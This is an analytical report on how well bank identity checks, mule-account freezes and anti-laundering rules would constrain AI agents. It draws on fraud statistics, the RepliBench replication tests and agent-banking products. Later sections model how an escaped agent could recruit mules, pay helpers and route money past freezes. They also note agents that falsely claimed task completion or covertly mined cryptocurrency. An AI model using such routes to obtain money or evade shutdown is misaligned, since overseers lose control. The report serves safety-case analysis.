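The FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* gives separate results for transfers within the United States, so readers can work out the international rate. The Singapore figures in the table come from the Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025* and *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026*. Both agencies use "recovery" for money they have frozen, which victims may not have got back.

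| Scheme | Frozen | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI, domestic transfers, 2025 | $507 million | $833 million in 3,574 incidents | 61% |
| FBI, international transfers, 2025 | $172 million | $331 million in 326 incidents | 52% |
| Singapore, 2025 | S$140.5 million | S$913.1 million, all reported scam losses | 15% |
| Singapore, first half of 2026 | S$97.7 million | S$410.6 million, all reported scam losses | 24% |

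The FBI's rates are higher mainly because it counts only the incidents its team took up, which had to meet certain criteria and averaged almost $300,000. Victims reported losing more than $17.7 billion to cyber-enabled fraud in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*. The team froze $679 million, about 4% of that. Singapore's figures are a better guide to how much scam money a well-organised police force can catch.

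The FBI tells victims that "time is of the essence", but it publishes a single success rate covering both fast and slow reports. That rate, 61%, is surprisingly high given that more than half of the money that left mule accounts at Lloyds went within an hour. Large sums may be harder to move without attracting attention, partly because they are too big to withdraw from a cash machine. In August 2025 a couple buying a home sent more than $449,000 to a fraudster impersonating their attorneys. The real attorneys could not reach the recipient's bank, but the FBI's team did and found all the money still there.

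Splitting the money makes it harder to freeze. The FBI says a criminal who takes over an account may send 50 or more payments at once to accounts at several banks, each of which has to act. For victims aged 60 and over, who mostly reported account takeovers or fake technical support, the team froze about 50% of the money.

Singapore's improvement in 2026 came from non-crypto losses, of which police froze about 26% in the first half of the year, up from 16% in 2025. The rate for cryptocurrency stayed at about 12%. Part of the reason may be that losses to business email compromise, in which criminals pose as a supplier or manager to divert a company's payments, almost tripled from a year earlier. These losses are often large bank transfers, the kind of case the FBI's team has traditionally handled. The crypto figures are approximate because the Singapore Police Force counts a bank transfer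 to a fake crypto platform as a non-crypto loss.

### Refunds are not recoveries

In Britain, banks refund most victims of authorised fraud, but mostly with their own money. Victims got back 88% of eligible losses, or £316 million, between October 2024 and March 2026, according to Payment Systems Regulator figures updated in July (PSR, 2026). Nasdaq Verafin's *Fraud remains a national security threat as criminals steal almost £1.3 billion*, a reproduced UK Finance press release, gives a rate of 61% for 2025, but that figure covers more kinds of payment and account, including some that banks do not have to refund.

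Banks recover much less from criminals than they refund to victims. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, found that victims' banks recovered 16% of the value of eligible claims from the accounts that received the money or passed it on. They recovered at least some money in 28% of claims. Victims receive refunds for about 88% of eligible losses, so the refund rate is a very poor measure of how hard it is for a criminal to keep stolen money.

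### What happened when banks had to pay

The refunds became compulsory in October 2024, which created a test of what happens when a control tightens. For most domestic transfers, the victim's bank must now refund up to £85,000 per claim, and the bank that received the money pays half. Receiving banks had generally paid nothing before, so the mule accounts they host now cost them money directly.

Frontier Economics collected data from 23 payment firms. In the year after the rule began, the value of scam payments sent through Faster Payments was about 21% lower than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. Firms reported better monitoring of incoming payments and more use of outside software to find mule accounts. Fewer reported new measures to stop stolen money moving on to the next account.

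The rule applied to every firm at once, so there was no comparison group. The best evidence that it caused the fall is that the firms with the most to lose improved the most. The five firms that had received the most fraud relative to their payments cut that rate by between 52% and 94%, while the five that had received the least cut it by 23% at most. Some of this difference would probably have appeared anyway, because a few large scams can put a firm among the worst in one period by chance, and its rate will then tend to fall in the next. But interviews with firms also suggest that the rule mattered, and one firm called it "the main driver behind the investment" in its fraud controls.

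UK Finance reports that losses to authorised fraud rose by 19% in 2025, which appears to contradict this. But it dates each scam by when the bank closed the claim, whereas Frontier Economics uses the date of the payment. Victims of investment scams take as long as 18 months on average to report them, so many claims closed in 2025 concern payments made before the rule. To keep the comparison fair, the evaluation counted only scams that victims reported within six months. If fraudsters responded to the rule by turning to scams that take longer to discover, the evaluation would wrongly show some of that shift as a reduction.

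Some fraud also seems to have moved to payments that the rule does not cover. Losses on international transfers from personal accounts rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the rule caused all of that £39 million increase, the increase offset just over half of the £73 million fall. Scam payments to crypto exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million, but they had been growing since early 2023, before the regulator had settled the details of the rule. Most of these payments are already included in the total that fell by 21%, so subtracting them would count them twice.

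The rule's net benefit depends heavily on how much fraud it displaced. Firms spent an estimated £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration, which leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. Frontier Economics estimates a range from a £4 million loss to an £8 million gain when it also allows for scams that take longer to surface and attributes the whole rise in international fraud to the rule. It still thinks the benefit was probably positive, because fraud might otherwise have grown. The regulator plans to consult on changes in December 2026, according to the PSR's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026).

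The sharp falls in fraud received by the worst firms are the most relevant result for someone who needs an account to receive money. Before the rule, the firms with the highest rates received 25 to 40 times as much fraud, relative to their payments, as those with the lowest. Criminals had been able to choose the easiest firms, and several of those firms became much harder to use within about two years.

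### How long a mule account lasts

The value of a mule account to a criminal depends on how long it works before the bank closes it. British closure counts do not show this because they record when an account closed, but not when its holder first moved criminal money. Even if banks published the interval, an average based on closed accounts would be too short because it would leave out accounts still in use. Suppose banks close 50 mule accounts after ten days each, and another 50 are still in use after a year. The average for the closed accounts is ten days, but the average for all 100 is more than six months.

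In one American case, criminals kept using an account after a bank had frozen it, apparently without knowing about the freeze. In March 2025 an elderly home buyer in Missouri sent more than $1.3 million to the account, and the FBI's team got the bank to freeze the money. The account's owner was himself the victim of another scam, and fraudsters had told him to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. The next month a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. Because of the earlier freeze, the recipient's bank questioned the payment, and the city's bank recalled it.

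Since October 2025, Singapore has been able to restrict money mules themselves as well as their accounts. Known mules may lose access to digital banking, cash machines and card payments. By February 2026 the police had placed 550 mules under restrictions, a small number compared with the more than 7,000 suspected mules and scammers they investigated in 2025. The scheme now also covers new crypto accounts and, since July 2026, the use of Singpass, the national digital identity, to open bank accounts or register companies. It is one of the few controls aimed at people who would pass an identity check using their real identity, but it works only after the police have caught them once.

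### The share of criminal proceeds that governments confiscate

Estimates suggest that authorities freeze or confiscate only a small share of criminal money. In 2011 the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that authorities seized or froze much less than 1% of the criminal money laundered through the financial system, and probably about 0.2%. Europol estimated in 2016 that EU countries had provisionally seized or frozen about 2.2% of criminal proceeds and finally confiscated about 1.1%. Estimates of total criminal income are rough, but even if the true total were half the UN's estimate, the 0.2% would rise only to 0.4%.

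Ronald Pol, who studies anti-money-laundering (AML) policy, argued in 2020 that it may be the least effective of all policy experiments. He calculated that AML rules affect less than 0.1% of criminal finances and cost firms more than a hundred times what governments recover. He also argued that countries judge the system by whether they have adopted the right rules and seldom check whether it reduces crime. The shell company experiments support part of this, since FATF's grades were poor predictors of what company providers did.

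Police can freeze a much larger share of scam losses than of other criminal money because scams have victims, who report the crime and can say where they sent the money. People who buy drugs don't report the payments, and neither did the American companies that unknowingly paid North Korean programmers. Nobody would have a reason to call the bank about an AI agent that earned money by working or spent money its owner had given it, either. Singapore's 15% to 24% would be much too high an estimate for such payments.

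Controls can reduce criminal income even when the confiscation rate is low, because that rate leaves out the crime they deter. Suppose controls deter a fraction d of criminal income and governments confiscate a fraction r of the rest. Criminals then lose d + (1 − d)r of what they would have had. If r is 1% and d is zero, they lose 1%. If d is 30%, they lose about 31%, yet the confiscation rate is still 1%. If two thirds of the deterred income comes back through other crimes, the controls have prevented only about 10% of criminal income, and the confiscation rate doesn't measure this displacement either.

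The rate also leaves out what criminals spend to avoid being caught. A criminal who pays a mule a 10% commission gives up ten times what he would expect to lose to confiscation at a 1% rate. Card fraud offers some evidence that controls can make crime less profitable without making it rarer. Criminals committed fraud on 44% more cards in Britain in 2025 than in 2018, but took 11% less money. The average loss per case fell from £410 in 2015 to £158 in 2025. UK Finance attributes much of this fall to one-time passcodes and other security checks, although criminals now trick customers into revealing the codes.

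These effects weaken Pol's comparison of costs with recoveries, which gives deterrence no value. They do not show that AML rules deter a great deal of crime, because nobody has measured d for the rules as a whole. The closest evidence comes from the British refund rule, which worked by making banks pay for fraud, but most laundering costs the bank nothing unless a regulator finds out.

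## Tests and public episodes of AI agents meeting identity checks

Everyone in the fraud records who got past financial controls was human, and there is much less evidence about AI agents. A British government laboratory has tested models on a simulated identity check, and several companies have launched products that let agents use financial accounts. Most public information about those products comes from the companies themselves.

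### A simulated identity check

The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, released in April 2025, is a set of tests for the abilities an AI system would need to copy itself across the internet without human help. The institute lists four: extracting the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), obtaining money or computing power, running copies on new machines, and keeping those copies out of human control. In one of the 20 families of tasks, the model had to pass a simple simulated KYC check with a fabricated identity. All seven models the institute tested failed this task completely.

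The institute inferred that models would face "significant barriers" to using traditional finance "without human enablers". That qualification matters because the task covers only false identities, not borrowed accounts. The models had some success at persuading simulated people to give them money, which takes similar skills to persuading someone to lend an account. They were also good at handling cryptocurrency transactions, so failing the identity check would not have cut them off from money altogether.

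The best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, but the score was the chance of at least one success in ten attempts. A model that succeeds with probability p on each attempt scores 1 − (1 − p)^10, so a score of 50% needs a p of only about 6.7%. This measure suits a risk that needs only one success, and failing all ten attempts is more informative than failing one. Even so, ten failures are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as high as 26% per attempt. If seven equally capable models each failed ten times, that upper limit would fall to about 4%.

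A model can also fail because it doesn't try, and such a failure doesn't show that it can't do the task. The institute saw models claim to have finished tasks without taking any action, refuse to continue after noticing that they were in a simulation, and skip steps that seemed ethically dubious. It does not report how often this affected the identity check.

The institute expected later models to do substantially better on the check, because image generation had improved since it ran the test. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, shows rapid progress overall but not whether models improved on this check. On 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models had exceeded 60%. The report mentions KYC checks as an example of what RepliBench covers, but it gives no separate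 score for them and does not make clear whether they are among the 11. Even if they are, a model could average 60% while scoring zero on the identity check and 66% on each of the other ten.

The UK AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* stresses that these abilities were improving only in controlled, simplified environments. A real bank can check a credit bureau or fraud register as well as documents, and it monitors the account after opening it. But a real applicant can look for a firm with weak checks, such as Monzo when it opened accounts for people who gave Buckingham Palace as their address. A simulated check is therefore harder to pass than the checks at some real firms and easier than those at others.

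Both publications cover only models released by October 2025, so a developer who wants to argue that a 2026 model would fail the same check needs to test that model.

### Wallets and delegated accounts

Most agents that handle money don't need to deceive anyone, because a customer has given them access. The UK AI Security Institute examined more than 1,000 public software connections that give agents financial tools. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of new connections let agents make transactions, such as transferring assets, as well as read data. The institute did not verify that the tools worked as their publishers claimed.

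Crypto gives an agent the most freedom, because a wallet needs only a private key. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) contrasts this with traditional finance, where an agent "cannot simply appear as a counterparty" and someone must accept liability for it.

Payment standards for agents build on this freedom. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes x402, a standard that Coinbase started. An agent asks a server for some data, the server replies with a price and payment instructions, and the agent pays and repeats the request. The agent doesn't need a billing account with the seller. In early 2026 x402 already had some users, while several competing standards were still drafts or proposals.

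Mao and colleagues also distinguish four levels of autonomy. An agent might only give advice, carry out types of transaction a human has approved in advance, act freely within a policy that humans review periodically, or manage money by itself towards goals a human has set. The account could be in the same customer's name at all four levels, so a bank that has identified the customer still doesn't know how much the agent decides.

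Customers can now choose among these levels at some large firms. SiliconANGLE reports that Coinbase lets outside agents trade from a customer's main balance or from a separate portfolio. The customer can ask for a single recommendation or let the agent run a strategy. At launch, limits on trade size and spending were still "coming soon", according to The Next Web's *Coinbase launches an AI agent that can trade crypto*. Despite its title, PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026) describes a business account, from the payments company Ant International, that agents can use under set permissions.

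Some AI agents use customer accounts without the bank's approval. *US banks have detected unvetted AI agents accessing customer bank accounts* (Hale, 2026) shows that banks can spot at least some of them.

### Meow

Meow, a San Francisco company, provides business banking through two partner banks, which it names as Cross River Bank and Grasshopper Bank. In April 2026 it began letting agents apply for accounts as well as use them.

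Crawford (2026) says in the launch announcement, *AI Agents Can Now Open and Run Your Business Bank Account*, that a customer can use an agent to apply for an account, "complete KYC" and get approved. The Miami Herald, relying on the launch materials, repeated in *AI agents can now open bank accounts and move your money* that the agent can complete the identity checks.

*Agent-Native vs. Agent-Compatible*, a more detailed account by Meow's chief executive (Arvanaghi, 2026), shows that a human completes the identity check. The agent signs up with an email address, enters the company's details and sends the company's human owner a link to Plaid, an identity verification firm. The owner submits a Social Security number, a driving licence and a selfie, and Plaid tells Meow whether the owner has passed. The agent receives a digital key to the account only after the owner passes.

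Someone at Archetype, an investment firm, described testing the service in *Meow Lets AI Agents Open and Run Bank Accounts* (2026). The tester typed one instruction and did nothing else until a human had to approve the verification documents. Archetype says the agent "isn't the legal account holder". Arvanaghi also said, in Valliani's interview *How Meow Built Agentic Banking and Agent Payment Rails, with Brandon Arvanaghi* (2026), that the account stays in the name of a person or company, and that agents could not hold accounts themselves unless Congress acted. According to Meow's *How AI Agents Compliantly Operate Business Accounts Within KYC and AML Rules*, the company runs its checks on the business and its human owners, "not on the AI software itself".

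None of this is independent testing, because Archetype is an investor in Meow. But both firms' statements that the agent does not hold the account are fairly credible, because their story would be more exciting if it did. Meow does, however, have a regulatory reason to emphasise the human's role. Archetype's claim that the process takes about a minute deserves more caution.

Meow offers three levels of permission. An agent can have read-only access to the account, prepare payments for a human to approve, or pay without approval within limits the owner sets. The second level is the default. Crawford promised in the announcement that "No approval means no movement", but a month later Arvanaghi described the third level, which the owner must opt into.

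The owner can delete the agent's key at any time, which ends its access immediately but does not recover money already sent. If the owner sets a daily cap of $5,000 and takes three days to notice a problem, the agent can send at most $15,000. If the owner limits only the size of each payment, the agent can still empty the account through many small payments. A list of approved recipients gives stronger protection because it also restricts where the money can go.

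These limits protect an owner who wants to keep the agent under control. An owner who doesn't care could pass Plaid's check honestly, choose the highest level of autonomy and never look at the account again. The bank would have the right person on file and the account would be lawful, but the agent would be deciding what to pay, and the identity check cannot establish who makes those decisions.

Since 28 May, Meow's agents have also been able to form companies. In *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company*, Arvanaghi (2026) suggests giving each agent its own company, bank account and card. One person's identity check could then cover dozens of companies run by software, much as a professional nominee's does for shell companies. The owner could still cut off each agent, but would have to notice which one was misbehaving.

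### Manfred

On 1 May 2026, ClawBank, a project that builds financial tools for agents, said that its agent Manfred had formed an American company without direct instruction, according to JBizNews. BlockEden.xyz's *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells blockchain infrastructure, adds that Manfred opened a federally insured bank account in the new company's name and that no human signed the founding documents.

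| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Manfred's company exists | ClawBank cited an Ohio registration for Aineko LLC |
| The company has a federal tax number | ClawBank's statement |
| Manfred has a bank account | A manifesto published in Manfred's name |
| Manfred formed the company without direct instruction | ClawBank's statement |

The registration is the easiest part to check, but a company's existence is little evidence of who filled in the forms. The claim about the bank account is the weakest. JBizNews reports that Manfred's manifesto mentioned an account before the company appeared in the Ohio register, whereas BlockEden.xyz says the account is in the company's name. If Manfred already had an account then, either it was in another name or there were two accounts.

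BlockEden.xyz calls the episode historic but explains why a human was probably involved. The application for a tax number must name a "responsible party", a natural person with their own taxpayer number. Banks also have to identify the people behind a business account. Either the paperwork names a human, such as ClawBank's founder Justice Conder, or it contains statements that the tax authority would consider inaccurate. BlockEden.xyz found that ClawBank had not explained which.

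The post also argues that Aineko LLC would have to report its owners under the Corporate Transparency Act, but FinCEN's 2025 exemption covers the company, so outsiders have one fewer way to find out who owns it.

Press coverage does not show whose identity passed the check. Gadget Review's *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet* says Manfred "purportedly" formed the company, and quotes Conder's claim that this was a first "to the company's knowledge". Unless ClawBank or its bank reveals whose identity it was, the episode is not evidence that an agent can pass an identity check.

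### Companies controlled by software

Legal scholars had considered a company without humans long before Manfred. In 2014 the American law professor Shawn Bayern argued that existing law might allow one. In his scheme, a person forms a limited liability company and adopts an operating agreement that commits it to follow a program's decisions. The person then withdraws, leaving the company with no members. The program is not a legal person, but it controls a company that is one and can own property and make contracts.

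Lynn LoPucki, another American law professor, saw the idea as a real danger. He argued in 2018 that such companies would do best in crime, because nobody in charge could go to prison, and that a company would give software an identity to hide behind. He also thought governments would struggle to stop them, because states and countries compete for company registration fees and a company can move if one government tightens its rules.

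Critics reply that lawmakers never intended this, and that many American laws dissolve a company that has had no members for a set period, often 90 days. Supporters have suggested avoiding dissolution by having two companies own each other. Courts have not settled whether this arrangement would survive a challenge, and a judge might well look for the human who set it up.

Even if the structure is valid, the company still has to find a bank. The EU's fallback of identifying senior managers would not help, because a company with neither owners nor human managers has nobody to identify. The company might hire a nominee, as shell companies do, or keep its money in crypto.

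Software can run a company in practice without Bayern's structure, because an owner can do whatever an agent recommends. That owner can still change their mind, but under Bayern's structure nobody has the authority to switch the software off or take the company back unless a court or the state steps in.

### Know your agent

Banks and technology firms have proposed "know your agent" checks to establish who or what is using an account. Retail Banker International describes them as an extension of KYC. A firm would identify the agent, confirm what its owner has authorised it to do, and record what it does. The aim is to tie every agent to a verified person who is liable for it, and to let that person or the firm withdraw its access.

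Sumsub, an identity verification company, launched a product in January 2026 that ties AI agents to verified humans, according to Help Net Security's *Sumsub's AI Agent Verification binds automation to verified human identity* (2026). The software detects automated activity, estimates its risk and asks the responsible human for a liveness check in riskier cases. Biometric Update's *VeryAI leverages palm biometrics to bind AI agents to users* describes a rival system in which the owner scans a palm to register an agent and its permitted actions. The agent receives a digital credential that other firms can check, and the owner must scan a palm again when the agent attempts something sensitive, such as a payment.

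In October 2026, World, which sells biometric proof that a user is a unique human, announced a product that links agents to the people they represent. The product is aimed at finance, but no bank was among its named partners, according to Biometric Update's *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*. The claims about how well these systems work come from the vendors.

Requiring account holders to approve payments repeatedly could make rented accounts less useful. Today, a mule who hands over a login may never hear from the criminal again. If an agent made 200 payments a month and a tenth of them needed a live scan, the account holder would have to be available 20 times a month and could refuse or ask for more money each time. The check could still fail if the mule cooperated, or if an owner approved every request without reading it.

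The checks also depend on finding agents whose owners haven't registered them. Suppose agents account for 1% of a million logins, and a bank's software detects 95% of those but wrongly flags 1% of human logins. If the bank blocked every flagged login, it would block 9,500 by agents and 9,900 by people. Asking for a liveness check instead would be less disruptive, but it would let through any agent whose account holder was willing to help.

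Registration at the start may not be enough either. Gong notes that an agent may rely on an outside model, a data provider, a wallet operator and other agents, each with its own software. A bank might confirm that the owner authorised the agent but still not know whether a particular payment stayed within the owner's instructions. Gong therefore argues for "bounded autonomy", in which agents act within a defined mandate and leave evidence that others can check.

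### What regulators had said by late 2026

In August 2026 the Hong Kong government announced a new round of its AI trial scheme, with 30 financial institutions and 27 technology partners. The trials cover agents in customer onboarding, payments and insurance claims, and test whether AI can supervise other AI. PYMNTS's *Hong Kong Tests ‘Know Your Agent’ Controls in Payment Workflows* (2026) describes the trials as an early attempt to identify the agents that act for customers. One participant, the payments arm of the telecoms company HKT, will test a way to register and verify agents that start payments, according to HKT (2026).

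In mainland China, the Payment & Clearing Association, an industry body, issued a convention on payments by agents. Linklaters' *Asia Fintech Payments Regulatory Bulletin September 2026* (2026) reports that members must explore "know your agent" checks alongside KYC and file with the association before they launch autonomous payment services. Exploring a check is a much weaker duty than carrying one out, but the association should at least learn from the filings which services exist.

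IT Brief New Zealand reports that European work was under way through new payment rules and the EU's AI Act, and that the law is unclear about who bears the loss when an agent decides on a payment. One option is to split losses equally between the sending and receiving firms, as Britain does for payment fraud. That could be expensive because agents can approve many payments quickly.

Regulators have been firmer about banks' own use of AI. The Standard's *Banks need take accountability in using AI says HKMA* (2026) reports that Raymond Chan, an enforcement official at the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, said the authority would never accept a bank's excuse that a machine had caused a failure in its controls. Meow similarly holds customers responsible for whatever their agents do. This gives a business owner with assets a good reason to set tight limits on an agent, but gives much less reason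 to someone who has no money and has lent their name for a fee.

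## What the evidence on human fraud supports in a safety argument about AI

It is roughly true that people routinely get past identity checks and that an AI agent could use the same means. This doesn't quite show that the checks are an unreliable limit on AI agents, because agents differ from human fraudsters in ways that make some frauds harder for them and others easier.

### Testing the premises

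"Routinely" could mean that many attempts succeed in total or that any one attempt is likely to succeed. The total is high, since British firms closed the accounts of 238,396 suspected mules in 2025. Nobody knows how likely any one attempt to open or borrow a bank account is to succeed, because researchers have counted attempts mainly in emails to company providers and in laboratory tests of software.

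National totals also combine the work of many offenders. If 5,000 recruiters (an invented number) had supplied those 238,396 accounts, each would have found about one a week. That rate would be enough for an agent that needs one account, but not for one that needs 1,000 within a month.

The premise that an agent could use the same means is harder to test. The UK AI Security Institute argues that a model that can't perform all the component tasks in RepliBench probably can't replicate. That holds only for tasks a model can't avoid. Every model failed the institute's simulated identity check, but a fabricated identity is only one way to get money. An agent might instead use its owner's account, borrow a stranger's or earn cryptocurrency. Marino and Juels mention an agent under development at Alibaba that opened covert network tunnels to mine cryptocurrency without being told to. A developer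 who cites the failed identity check therefore also has to address these alternatives.

### How agents differ from human fraudsters

Mules can refuse, steal the money or go to the police. Florêncio and Herley point out that a mule who receives too much at once may keep it and give up future commissions. A human gang can threaten the mule, and some gangs recruit in their own neighbourhoods. An agent can't visit anyone. It also isn't anyone's friend or relative, and in the Home Office survey friends and relatives made up a large share of the people asking others to act as mules.

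Synthetic identities are also poorly suited to an agent that must act quickly, because fraudsters may spend months or years building a credit record. By then, the developer may have retired or retrained the model. The delay matters less for an agent that needs only a basic account without credit.

Agents also make expensive mistakes that would soon leave a human launderer without money or partners. Marino and Juels describe one that sent someone cryptocurrency tokens worth $450,000 instead of a $100 tip. Another sent $100,000 to an attacker who had secretly given it a command.

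The threat of prison does not deter an AI agent. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) considers an agent that plans a crime and hires people through online job platforms. Workers who do not know they are helping with a crime lack criminal intent, and the law does not recognise intent in software, so there may be nobody to convict. Krook proposes holding users and hired workers liable, even without intent, for risks that are common knowledge. This would give an agent's owner a reason to supervise it, but it would not deter an agent that has escaped its owner's control, which is the case that worries safety researchers most. Such an agent might still avoid fraud attempts that could get it shut down.

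Copies of a model can also approach hundreds of people at once, without the rest a human recruiter needs. How much this helps an agent recruit people depends on how persuasive the copies are and whether they can reach people at all.

### Recruiting strangers

The best evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the last, participants chatted by text with either an AI model or a professional fundraiser, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, the fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6p and the AI by 21.3p.

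The AI's lead over the fundraisers was less impressive in the share of people who donated anything, which was six percentage points higher with the AI. This is the closer comparison for mule recruitment, because a person either lends an account or doesn't. Lending an account also risks prosecution, while donating part of a bonus costs only pennies.

Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from how fast it writes. In the experiments on political opinions, the AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and length, it did no better than elite debaters they had coached. An agent posing as a human recruiter would have to slow down to avoid looking like a program, and would probably lose its advantage in each conversation. It could still deceive people, because participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated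 to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). This is worrying because recruiters deceive many mules.

The number of chats an agent can hold may matter more than its skill. The fundraising chats lasted about ten minutes, so a person working eight hours could hold 48 a day, one at a time. Two hundred copies of an agent working around the clock could hold 28,800 a day. If one chat in 1,000 produced an account (an invented rate), the person would need about three weeks to get one, while the copies would get about 29 a day.

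That calculation holds only if strangers will talk to the agent. Hackenburg and colleagues used volunteers, and they note that authentication and verification systems limit who can use messaging platforms. An agent would therefore need to pass those platforms' identity checks before it could recruit anyone to help it pass a bank's. Thousands of similar messages would also be easier to spot than a few dozen. The effect of persuasion fades too. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. This matters much more for a mule who must keep forwarding payments than for one who hands over a login once.

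An agent with some money could pay helpers without persuading them of anything. RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026, lets agents post jobs for people. Mehta and Deshkumar collected 303 of its listings that month for *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026). About a third were posted through software connections. Some of these were posted seconds apart, which suggests automation, though a human may have set it up. The median pay was $25 per worker. One listing offered $150 in cryptocurrency for each verified financial account, and 35 people applied.

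Those 35 applications are evidence of interest at less than half the AU$500 that BioCatch says Australian gangs pay, but they do not show that anyone handed over an account. Across all the listings, requesters had filled fewer than 3% of the 12,049 places on offer. RentAHuman now advertises more than 787,000 profiles, though a profile shows only that someone signed up.

It is also unclear how many of the employers are agents. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) reports an analysis of 779 listings, of which 676 (87%) were labelled "human". The labels are nearly useless as evidence, because in the February sample the platform labelled 300 of 303 listings as human, including every one that arrived through a software connection. The founder's statement that most listings come from people who run or use agents is more informative. Pérez Colomé also describes a listing that offered €9, without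 giving a reason, for someone to walk in circles outside Porto's city hall and film it. Somebody did it. Some people will evidently do unexplained work for very little, at least when the task is legal.

Helpers may also doubt that an anonymous agent will pay them. Marino and Juels argue that smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that can pay automatically when someone meets a condition, remove this problem. But smart contracts don't protect the agent from a mule who keeps the money passing through the account.

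### A simple cost model

To judge whether the controls would limit an agent, a defender needs to estimate how much money gets through and how many accounts it takes. Suppose account holders keep a fraction f as their fee, the money goes through k transfers, and banks freeze a fraction r at each transfer. The share that survives is

S = (1 − f)(1 − r)^k.

With a fee of 10% and two transfers at which banks freeze 15% each, S is 0.9 × 0.85², or about 65%. These values are illustrative. Singapore's police froze about 15% of reported scam losses in 2025, but that figure covers the whole chain of transfers, so applying it twice overstates how much money is frozen. Applying it once raises S to about 77%. If mules keep a fifth of the money in the two-freeze case, S falls from 65% to 52%.

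Whether losing a third of the money stops anyone depends on what the money cost to obtain. A scheme loses money once S falls below the cost of obtaining each pound. The table shows how far a defender would have to change one parameter, with the others held fixed, to reach that point.

| Parameter | Starting value | If each pound costs 50p to obtain | If each pound costs 10p to obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
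| Share that banks freeze at each transfer | 15% | 25% | 67% |
| Account holders' fee | 10% | 31% | 86% |
| Number of transfers | 2 | 4 | 14 |

An agent that earned money by working, and spent half of it on computing power, would lose money if banks froze a quarter of each transfer. A fraud that gets money cheaply would stay profitable until they froze two thirds. But banks are least likely to freeze earned money, because no victim complains. If the share they freeze, r, is close to zero, about 90% of the money survives however many transfers there are. Defenders have little control over the number of transfers, which criminals choose, or over the fee, which would have to triple before it mattered even to the less profitable scheme.

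Defenders have more influence over the number of accounts an agent needs. An agent needs M/c accounts to receive a sum M, where c is the amount each account carries before its bank closes it. To end up with £100,000 at a survival rate of 65%, the agent must start with about £154,000. If each account carries £5,000, it needs 31 accounts to receive the money, and more for the second transfer. The 31 would fall to four if banks let each account carry £50,000, and rise to 308 if they closed each one after £500.

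Every extra account gives investigators another chance to discover the agent. If each account has an independent 5% chance of leading an investigator back to the agent, the chance that at least one does is about 19% with four accounts, 80% with 31 and almost 100% with 308. The 5% is a guess, and it could be far too high, since an investigator who finds a mule may learn nothing about the employer except a username and a crypto address.

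The model can also give a limit as a sum of money. If an agent can get only ten accounts, each carrying £5,000, it keeps about £32,500. To keep the agent's take below £10,000, banks would have to close each account after about £1,500, or freeze 53% of the money at each transfer instead of 15%. Closing accounts sooner looks more achievable, because monitoring software can do it without waiting for a victim's report, but it would also close the accounts of many honest people who receive an unusual payment of £1,500.

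### The case for relying on the controls

Florêncio and Herley provide the best evidence that financial controls can matter more than logins and passwords. In 2007 the four largest US investment firms by assets together attracted less than 1% of phishing attacks, while 40% of phishing sites targeted PayPal. One of the four, Fidelity, managed about $1.3 trillion and let customers log in with only a password. PayPal handled $12 billion of transactions that year and offered a stronger login. Florêncio and Herley conclude that criminals avoided Fidelity because getting money out was much harder.

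They also explain why banks should want to police mules. A bank that lets a customer send an irreversible payment is in effect lending money, because it bears the loss if the incoming money was stolen and the customer can't repay. They suggest that banks recover about 30% from mules. A bank can protect itself by asking the sending bank whether the original payment was genuine, which also shortens the time a mule is useful. The British refund rule provides more recent evidence that incentives work, since the five firms that had received the most fraud relative to their size cut it by at least half.

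A defender of the controls could add that detection should hurt an AI system more than it hurts a gang. A gang's other mules can carry on after a bank catches one, but if investigators trace one account to a model, its developer may be able to shut down every copy. An agent that needs 31 accounts would also have to deal with dozens of strangers, any of whom could report it.

This argument is strong for a model that runs only on its developer's computers and would need a large sum of stolen money, but much weaker in other cases. The PayPal comparison also shows that criminals go wherever it is easiest to get money out, and an agent may need only one such place. If an agent earns its money, no owner is trying to reverse the payment, as the North Korean workers' years of wages showed. To shut down every copy, someone must connect a mule's account with a particular model, and the developer must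 control the computers it runs on, so a shutdown won't work once the model has copied itself elsewhere.

### What each reading of the claim supports

An inability argument, as *Safety Cases* (2024) defines it, has to hold in any realistic setting. A control argument shows only that AI systems can't cause a catastrophe with control measures in place. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example control argument that also assumes nobody will steal the system's weights or modify it to get around its restrictions.

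An argument from identity checks is a control argument, because a competent agent could realistically work with a willing account holder. It is unusual because the developer does not run the controls. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches how a developer can divide an inability claim into capability red lines and show that a model does not cross them. Passing an identity check with a fabricated document could be one of these lines, but evidence of a model not crossing it would support only a narrow claim about false identities.

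Software can already control a crypto wallet, and an agent can spend from its owner's bank account, so a safety case should not claim that an AI cannot hold money at all.

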